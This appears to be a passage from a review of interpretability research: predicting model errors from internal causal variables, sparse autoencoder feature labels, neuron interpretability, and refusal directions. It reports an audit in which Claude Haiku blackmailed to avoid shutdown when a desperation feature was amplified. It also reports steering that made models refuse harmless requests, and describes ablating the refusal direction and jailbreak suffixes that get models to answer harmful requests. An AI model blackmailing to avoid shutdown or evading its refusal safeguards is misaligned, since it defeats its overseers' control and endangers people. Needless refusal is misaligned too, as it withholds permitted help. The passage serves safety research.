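2. Take dollar prompts in which only the lower-bound check is false, and replace the content of the lower-bound subspace with that from the lira prompt.
3. Count how many answers change from no to yes, then do the same for the upper bound.

If 15 of 16 answers change, the subspace clearly encoded "true" for the lira prompt, and the model's "yes" is probably right. If only half change, the model may have reached its "yes" in some other way, and the answer is suspect.

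The average has a simple interpretation. Let $V$ be the state of the variable in its subspace, $B$ the background (everything in the activation outside that subspace) and $Y$ the output. Then

$$P(Y \mid V) = \sum_B P(Y \mid V, B)\,P(B \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big]$$

The second step holds because the researchers draw the dollar prompts, which supply $B$, independently of the lira prompt, which supplies $V$. A high value means the state in the subspace produces the same answer against many backgrounds.

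The second predictor, value probing, needs no swaps once DAS has found the subspace. A linear classifier learns to read the variable's value from the subspace, using prompts that the model answered correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. A probability of 0.98 for "true" suggests that the model completed the check, whereas 0.55 is near the boundary between true and false and suggests an error. Neither predictor needs examples of wrong answers, but counterfactual simulation requires running the model again for every background prompt.

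### Results on familiar and altered prompts

The four tasks besides PriceTag were choosing the name that occurs only once, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues altered the prompts for each task in two ways, both of which lowered accuracy. They compared their predictors with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its output tokens, and with ordinary probes trained to separate right from wrong answers.

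For each task, the table gives AUROC on familiar prompts and then on prompts altered in one way. Where a method had several variants, the table gives the best variant's score.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, lira signs | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Choosing a name, Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
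| City's country, examples all from Suriname | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, extra option with a false hint | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, the probe did nearly as well as simulation, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.90. Across all ten alterations, the probe's average fell to 0.71, and the best confidence score averaged 0.72. Simulation came first in eight of the ten, and the paper reports its average gain over earlier baselines as 13.84%. Judging by the individual scores, this probably means percentage points, from about 0.72 to about 0.86.

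Part of this gain comes from reading the subspaces that DAS had found, where an ordinary correctness probe averaged 0.78 on altered prompts. The rest seems to come from testing the state against other backgrounds, since value probing averaged only 0.75. Even simulation's score depended on how the researchers read the model's answer. On the lira prompts, it was 0.856 when they extracted the yes or no from the model's output, but 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the first tokens.

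The city task shows most clearly that simulation still predicts errors well as prompts become less familiar. Each prompt gave two examples of cities with their country before asking about a third city, and Huang and colleagues varied which country the examples came from. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam but 72% of the time with examples from Suriname, presumably because it sometimes repeated "Suriname". The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while simulation stayed at about 0.93.

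Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted errors better, but some in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not its final answer is right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), which applies both predictors to a model that judges computer programs, similarly distinguishes whether a subspace controls the model's verdict, which a swap can show, from whether that verdict is correct.

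The advantage also shrinks when researchers know less about the mechanism. Exam questions on law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so the causal model covers only which option the language model picks. On these questions, simulation did slightly worse than confidence with familiar prompts and slightly better when an extra option gave a false hint. This is weak evidence that partial knowledge can help.

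### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers. A more ambitious aim is to predict the rule a model will follow on a whole class of inputs it has never seen. This is hard because the inputs it has seen often fit several rules. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that triggers masculine grammar might represent "doctor" or "male", and no one could tell which from that text alone.

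Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this kind of ambiguity on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Valid strings, such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested. Invalid training strings, such as ), failed both conditions. A model could therefore classify all the training strings correctly either by counting brackets or by checking how they nest. The test strings, such as ))((, had equal counts but bad nesting, so a counting model would accept them and a nesting model would reject them. Many models followed one of these two rules closely or leaned towards it, while 18 one-layer models used only the first bracket.

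The researchers looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the models processed familiar strings. In some attention heads, attention from the end of the string distinguished the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the test strings had no such head.

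When the researchers predicted the rule for held-out models, the presence of such a head gave an AUROC of 0.85. The models' depth, width and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) gave 0.95 without any inspection of the models' internals. The head was the better predictor when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the data used to fit the predictor. In that case it scored 0.73, while the training settings scored 0.54, little better than guessing.

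A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front starts with "Doesn't", while one that has learned the grammatical rule starts with "Does". The presence of an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted whether a model followed the grammatical rule, with an AUROC of 0.76. Of the models with such a head, 76% followed the rule, but the reported figures imply that about two thirds of all the models did, so finding the head improves the prediction only a little.

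Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. Ablating the heads changed almost nothing in the question models. In the bracket models, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one type of hierarchical head but strengthened it in models with another type, so a pattern that accompanies a rule can work against it. The strengthening appeared only when heads were sorted by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they were sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings, which the prediction uses, ablation tended to weaken the rule for both types. The question models are therefore the clearer example of a sign that predicts behaviour without causing it.

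These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features were the most reliable predictors, because the two studies predict different things. When judging one answer from one model, it helps to examine the state that produced it. But a by-product of learning a rule can be enough to guess which rule a model has learned, if the by-product appears regularly across similar models. Li and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with causal tests on familiar inputs. Their ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings.

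### Circuit stability

Both approaches require researchers to know the candidate algorithms. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a measure that seems to avoid this. A model that can really add should use much the same circuit for two-digit numbers as for eight-digit ones, so a circuit that changes with the length of the numbers is a warning sign. Sun gives every connection $e$ in the model a score instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit:

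$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $L$ measures performance on question $x$ with right answer $y$, and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that connection ablated. The connections are ranked by score for each version of a task, and the correlation between two versions' rankings measures how similar their circuits are. Circuit stability is the average of this correlation over pairs of versions.

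Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, in every combination of lengths. The circuits fell into about five groups, and the model used different circuits when the first number was longer than when the second was. Swapping the two numbers also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, adding brackets to logical expressions that contained only "not" changed the circuit and cut accuracy by 40%, although the brackets did not change the correct answer.

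When the expressions also contained "and", brackets could change the right answer. The circuits again differed, but accuracy stayed steady, and Sun treats the difference as something a competent model should show. So, again, we must already know how the task should be solved to judge whether a change of circuit is a bad sign. Sun also measured circuits and accuracy on the same kinds of problem, so the results show that the two vary together but do not test whether circuits predict accuracy on problems outside the study. Circuits that look different may also be interchangeable, as with the copying circuits in Pythia.

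### A competition on olympiad problems

Nobody has a causal model for olympiad mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) sets up a competition to test what can be predicted from model internals without one. Entrants receive a problem that a model solves correctly and must predict whether the model will still succeed after changes such as rewording, renamed variables, typos or irrelevant information. Some changes make the problem unsolvable, in which case the model must notice this to succeed. On one problem made unsolvable, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. In the organisers' trials, a probe on the activations predicted robustness with up to 58.37% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence with up to 69.23%, compared with 50% for guessing.

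The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page lists the closing workshop for 11 December 2026. No final ranking had appeared by 5 December, but one team has described its entry. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) report that when two of the four smaller models had robustness labels for the same problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs. Robustness in this data therefore depended largely on the problem, so a model's particular mechanism could explain little of it.

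They therefore trained probes to estimate a problem's difficulty, measured by how long one of the models reasoned about it, and predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust. This prediction was right for 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 18 for a fixed guess for each model and 24 for a rule based on the length of the problem's text. The team had looked at these cases before deciding that easier problems would have the robust answers, so the hidden validation sets are a fairer test. The probe was right for 10 of 14 cases in one set and 14 of 21 in the other, while fixed guesses were right for 9 and 12. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

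The relation reversed on the MATH dataset, where harder problems had more robust answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.35 there, compared with 0.88 on the competition's labelled cases. Ishraq and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the labels. In the competition, the change to the problem that determined the label was often an added premise that contradicted the problem, so the label reflected whether the model checked its premises. On MATH, it was usually a change of subject matter. The probe tracked difficulty on both datasets, but difficulty was associated with different kinds of failure. Pushing Qwen's activations along the probe's direction at one layer did not change the length of its reasoning, though a stronger push or one across more dimensions might have had an effect.

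The team also re-examined the organisers' probe and found that its 58.4% was the score of the best layer. The average across layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2%. Together with the reversal, these results suggest that nobody has yet shown a reliable internal sign of robust mathematical reasoning, at least for the smaller models in the competition.

### From correct answers to conduct

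Predicting errors is easier than predicting conduct in general, because researchers know what to look for when a task has a right answer. The price task has one right answer and a known algorithm for reaching it. No comparable algorithm exists for being honest with a customer, and an agent can act in many ways that are neither right nor wrong. The Harry Potter task comes closest to conduct, since the model succeeds by withholding what it knows. On reworded requests in that task, simulation scored 0.772 and confidence scored 0.739, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated trials.

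Counterfactual simulation also evaluates an answer the model has already produced. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates such properties of the current run from future behaviour, such as whether the model would give the same answer if run again or how its answer would change with the input. Li and colleagues did predict future behaviour in this sense, but they had designed the data to leave two main rules to choose between. A safety tester looking for unknown misbehaviour would not have a list of candidate rules.

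When the algorithm was known, the mapping from internal state to correctness transferred well to other prompts, such as from dollars to lira and from American names to Chinese ones. It did not transfer to other tasks, because each needs its own algorithm and subspace, and the difficulty probe's link to robustness reversed between two sets of mathematics problems. None of these studies tested whether a mapping found before further training still predicts errors afterwards. The method transferred across models better than any particular subspace did. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.89 in the base version of Llama-3-8B and 0.88 in Llama-2-13B-chat, but only on familiar prompts for the city task. The attention pattern for nested brackets was moderately predictive even for models trained with unfamiliar settings.

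## What labels on dictionary features and neurons predict

A tester with no list of candidate rules can start from the model's activations. An SAE finds features in them without anyone specifying a task or an algorithm, and a language model can then write a short label for each feature. An auditor could search the labels for "deception" and monitor the matching features. This works only if a label predicts which texts, beyond those used to write it, will activate the feature, or what the feature does to the model's output.

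### How a feature gets its label

Given an activation $x$ from one layer, an SAE computes a strength $z_i$ for each feature $i$ and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$z_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero, and $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants called biases. Each feature has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to $x$, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both vectors to reduce the average squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Some SAEs are also trained with a penalty on activity, while a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

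Suppose an activation has two numbers and a dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) for both reading and writing, and no biases. The activation (3, 4) produces the responses 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, only the largest response, 5, is kept, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly. A dictionary can therefore hold more features than an activation has numbers, if few are active at once. A typical dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features for activations of 2,304 numbers.

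Training doesn't name the features, so to label one, a program collects the passages that activate it most and asks a language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, holds such labels for millions of features. Researchers score a label by giving it to another model, which either predicts the feature's activation on every token (simulation) or picks out the passages that activate the feature (detection). The research group EleutherAI points out that simulation favours broad labels. A simulator that marks the word "stop" wherever it occurs can score well even if the feature responds only to some uses of the word.

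A dictionary with better label scores can be a worse description of the model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on random samples of activations and others on samples chosen to be far apart. The second group had better label scores in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstructions generally preserved the model's predictions less well.

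### Whether a feature responds to the same content elsewhere

SAE training uses no labelled examples, so its features might be less tied to a particular dataset than a probe is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested this with features for answerability, meaning whether the model recognises that a question can be answered. Probes on Gemma 2's residual stream beat the SAE features within each type of question. On other datasets, the features ranged from almost random to better than the probes. Good results on one dataset were not enough to identify the features that generalised.

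Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, kept the content of sentences fixed and changed only their form. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and a fixed rule converts one to the other. Karne took 300 sentences from news, children's and travel texts in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, added rewordings that native speakers checked, and recorded which features were active in Gemma-3-27B at the end of each sentence.

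Many features did follow meaning. The sets of features active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase had an average Jaccard index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features active on both versions, kept the ones whose Neuronpedia labels described content, and counted how often they failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
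|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Selecting features that respond to English and Russian gave those languages an advantage, so the fourfold difference between English and Serbian at layer 53 is an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because neither was used in the selection. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suspects that features work best on forms that were common in training. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian text uses Latin letters.

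The wording of the labels hardly mattered in this experiment. When Karne put back the features whose labels described language or spelling, the miss rates were statistically the same. The study is therefore better evidence about how consistently features respond to content than about how well any particular label describes them. Another feature with a similar meaning may have been active when the selected one was not. But an auditor who monitored only the selected feature would have missed the sentence, and could not have told from the labels where that would happen. Karne expects tools that translate whole activations into sentences to carry the same risk.

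### Why activating texts need not reveal an effect

Even a label that fits every text that activates a feature may not reveal what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, gives an example. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, two features from a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the SAE) became active on the same word. The passages that activated them most were about the colour green in computer code, and both features directly raised the logits of green-related tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting the other did not affect that answer, but it changed the answer to a question about the hex code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

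Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain how such differences can arise. The texts that activate a feature provide evidence about its encoder vector $e_i$, while its effect begins with its decoder vector $d_i$. They compared each vector with the model's vocabulary:

$$l_E^i = e_i W_E^\top, \qquad l_U^i = \text{FinalNorm}(d_i)\, W_U$$

Here $W_E$ holds the model's vectors for input tokens, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and FinalNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. The first list shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature, and the second shows which output tokens the feature directly promotes. Both lists can be computed without any text.

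In Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise a coherent group of input tokens are common in the early layers and rare after the first third of the model. Features that promote a coherent group of output tokens are almost absent at the start but make up more than half of the last layer. In the two Gemma 2 models, an average of about a quarter of the features passed the output test. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, so the change with depth is more informative than the shares themselves.

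Some features affect the model mainly by changing what attention heads in the next layer attend to, a role that a label listing words would not capture. Liu and Deng predicted from the weights which features would do this, then removed those features. For features predicted to change what a token attends to, the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a comparison feature. For features predicted to attract attention, it was 9 to 37 times.

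They tested the output list in the same way, by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream, where $z_i$ is the feature's activation. Removing a feature that promoted a coherent group of tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a feature of matched size without such a group. The feature with the coherent group had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. This difference follows partly from how the features were selected, because a vector that the unembedding maps strongly to one token will usually change that token's logit, especially near the end of the model. Liu and Deng also tested each feature on the passage that activated it most, where its effect should be large.

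Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured effects on more ordinary text. They studied features that stand for a single word, whose meanings leave little room for dispute. They identified these features by finding decoder vectors that pointed unusually close to one token's vector. They then ablated each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and measured the logit of its word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than when they ablated other features of similar strength.

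The typical effect was small, however. In the last quarter of the layers of two Gemma models, the average drop in the word's logit was between 0.04 and 0.26, and in the first quarter it was below 0.1. A drop of 0.1 reduces the odds of a word by about 10%. Features for numbers mattered most, and 58% moved the logit by more than 0.1. Only 13% of features for ordinary nouns, which made up half of the sample, had an effect that large. A label can therefore correctly identify the word a feature promotes but be of little use for predicting whether the model will produce that word.

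Cho and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the family of SAEs, meaning those that share a training recipe. After ablation in two Llama-based models, the word's rank among possible next tokens stayed within twice its former value for 96–98% of features, which suggests that other features made up for the loss. In the two Gemma 2 models the figure was 62–71%. But these SAEs belong to different language models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the SAE from that of the model. For two SAE families on the same model, the figures were 91% and 68% in Gemma-3-1B, but 71% and 68% in Gemma-2-2B. The choice of SAE can clearly matter, though less consistently than the comparison between the Llama-based and Gemma 2 models suggests.

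### Looking downstream

Anthropic's researchers tried to predict a feature's effects from the later features it promotes or suppresses. They weighted each connection by how often the two features are active together, so that connections that matter in real text rank highest. The green feature that affected the answer about grass was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the green feature that did not affect it was connected to features for the digits of colour codes.

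They then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. Only one feature in each group could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's language models, ranked the candidates. If it ranked the right feature $r$th out of $n$, its score was $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5.

| What the model saw about each feature | Average score |
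|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts that labels are normally based on did barely better than guessing. The researchers had deliberately chosen features that were difficult to tell apart, and ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Still, such cases come up in audits. The same team examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant could prevent its shutdown by blackmail. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only that feature made the model blackmail when the researchers strengthened it.

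### Different runs, different dictionaries

All of these methods take the dictionary as given, but a second SAE trained on the same model will contain somewhat different features. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

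Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds, keeping everything else the same. They called a feature stable if both of the other dictionaries had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 64% of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 features active at a time and 56% when it kept 128, but only 3% when it kept 256. At 256, nearly four fifths of the features were seldom or never active. Training on the same text in the same order probably made matches more likely than they would be between SAEs from different laboratories.

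The stable features seem to be real counterparts, since matched pairs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 in the two more stable settings. Six simple statistics from a single run predicted a feature's stability fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features recurred most often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to.

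This predictor also worked well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing. One of the statistics varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m and dominated the prediction. After the researchers rescaled the statistics to fit GPT-2 small, the score rose to 0.77. The two model families shared a similar underlying relation but needed different numerical rules.

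The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Both smaller runs came close to the largest in preserving the model's predictions. But in one SAE design, only 2% of the features from the 5-million-token run closely matched a feature from the largest run, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. Weaker matches could have unrelated labels, as when a feature for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. An auditor can therefore get different lists of concepts from two SAEs that preserve the model's predictions almost equally well.

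Ghosh and colleagues also summarise a 2026 reply to this worry, in which Gerasimov and others report that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that recur from seed to seed. Two SAEs could find the same plane in activation space but divide it up differently, just as every point on a map can be described using either north and east or northeast and northwest. If the points are spread evenly, neither pair of directions is better.

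If this is right, seed dependence only slightly weakens claims about what information a layer contains. It weakens labels more, because a label belongs to one direction, and a dictionary trained from a different seed may not have that direction. Unstable features contribute little on average, but so might a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour, which could be exactly what an auditor wants to find.

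### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model, so everyone who examines it finds the same ones. Researchers had largely given up on them because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. By autumn, other researchers were arguing that neurons are also interpretable.

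Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects the explanation for mixed neurons given in *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. According to Cammarata, no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so no feature was hidden in it. Cammarata also trained versions of the same image classifier with more modern architecture and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

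For language models, the essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. When a pole seemed to mix several jobs, the jobs had often grown out of one another. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata stresses that the 90% is rough, because it depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages in general.

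The companion paper has more systematic tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those networks on each pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

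- A judge model used a description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real values undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- Models used descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

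Comparison with random text is an easy test, because a description can be much too broad and still distinguish a relevant passage from an irrelevant one. The second test is harder and more informative, because it weights each error by how much it harms the model's predictions. The third test shows that a description can hold for text that was not used to write it, at least for very strong activations.

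Goodfire's tests mostly predict when a neuron fires, whereas Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic's Fellows programme. They interpreted the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs are a mixture, but it adds "John" in both cases. An existing automatic description, based on what activates the neuron, does not mention the name.

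The 1% figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it describes only what a neuron adds at one moment, and the same output can be useful in unrelated contexts.

### Objections, and what a readable neuron predicts

The first sceptical replies concerned how far these results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, single-network models. Goodfire's model needed 12% of its active neurons once inneratom-ai included a part that always runs, which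 Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens.

These measurements weaken the argument that understanding each neuron is enough to understand the model. If each token depends on 286,000 neurons, someone still has to work out how their contributions combine, even if every neuron's description is correct. The measurements do not contradict the claim that most neurons have one function, which inneratom-ai had yet to test.

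testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used, and whether the descriptions would hold for patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, for nonsense, for odd tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The post also proposes a useful minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. None of Goodfire's three tests checks this, because they all predict the neuron or its immediate contribution instead of what the model will go on to do.

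Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each was interpretable, but a neuron's description would not have shown whether the model's answer depended on it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit caused a similar problem.

Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour. They chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, without training anything. As steering vectors, these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is good evidence that an interpretable unit can be useful for control, provided the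 interpretation covers its output as well as its input. It is weaker evidence that such units are useful for prediction.

Features worked fairly well on reworded English prompts, but less reliably on Serbian ones. It was hard to predict how well they would work on other tasks. Answerability features ranged from useless to excellent on new datasets, and a "green" feature that had no effect on one question controlled the answer to another. Researchers have studied further training less, though Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. Cho and colleagues found that 24% of GPT-2's single-word features had a counterpart in Gemma with a similar description, but they did not test whether those pairs had the same effects. An ordinary dictionary describes only the model it was trained on, although some dictionaries cover several models at once.

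## The refusal direction

Steering with interpretable neurons has worked better than predicting behaviour from them. The best-known steering result concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls this behaviour.

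### One recipe in thirteen models

Arditi et al. (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations. They did this at every layer and for each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply, which gave many candidate vectors per model. They kept the one that controlled refusal best on a smaller set of prompts while changing little else.

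The refusal score counted replies containing stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A separate classifier judged whether each reply contained harmful content, since a reply can lack those phrases and still be harmless. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse ordinary requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction also proved necessary for refusal, since without it the models answered many harmful requests they would normally have declined.

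In Qwen 1.8B, activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction on harmful instructions and weakly on harmless ones. Appending a string that tricks the model into complying lowered the alignment to about the level of harmless instructions, although the request was just as harmful. A random string of the same length left the alignment high. This was one string in one model, but it suggests that the direction tracks whether the model will refuse more closely than whether the request is harmful.

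The refusal direction became the standard example of a simple link from feature to behaviour because a short procedure produced one vector per model, and that vector had a large effect in every model tried. Arditi and colleagues were more cautious than many who cite them. They called the result an existence proof and wrote that the meaning of the direction "remains unclear", since it might stand for harm or danger. The procedure cannot separate harmfulness from refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones.

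### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because they can't draw a picture or because the request is too incomplete to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 ordinary ones for each kind. They did this in the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

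In Gemma, the cosine between pairs of these directions ranged from −0.06 (wrongly refused harmless requests and incomplete requests) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes). Sampling error does not explain this spread, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had average cosines of at least 0.97. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing capabilities or missing information.

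Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. The table shows results for six of the directions in Gemma. The last column shows the most common reason given in the replies to 25 harmful prompts, with its share.

| Kind of refusal | Cosine with general safety direction | Harmful / harmless refused, strength 60 | Harmful / harmless refused, strength 100 | Usual reason given |
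|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | Harm or ethics (88%) |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| Unsupported capability | 0.30 | 95% / 69% | 99% / 96% | Inability (100%) |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% | Inability (100%) |
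| Incomplete request | 0.13 | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% | Unclear request (76%) |

The paper's main conclusion is that these directions all act as one control knob for whether the model refuses, while the choice of direction affects how it refuses. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, for example, the model answered a question about robbing an old lady with "I can't understand what you're saying".

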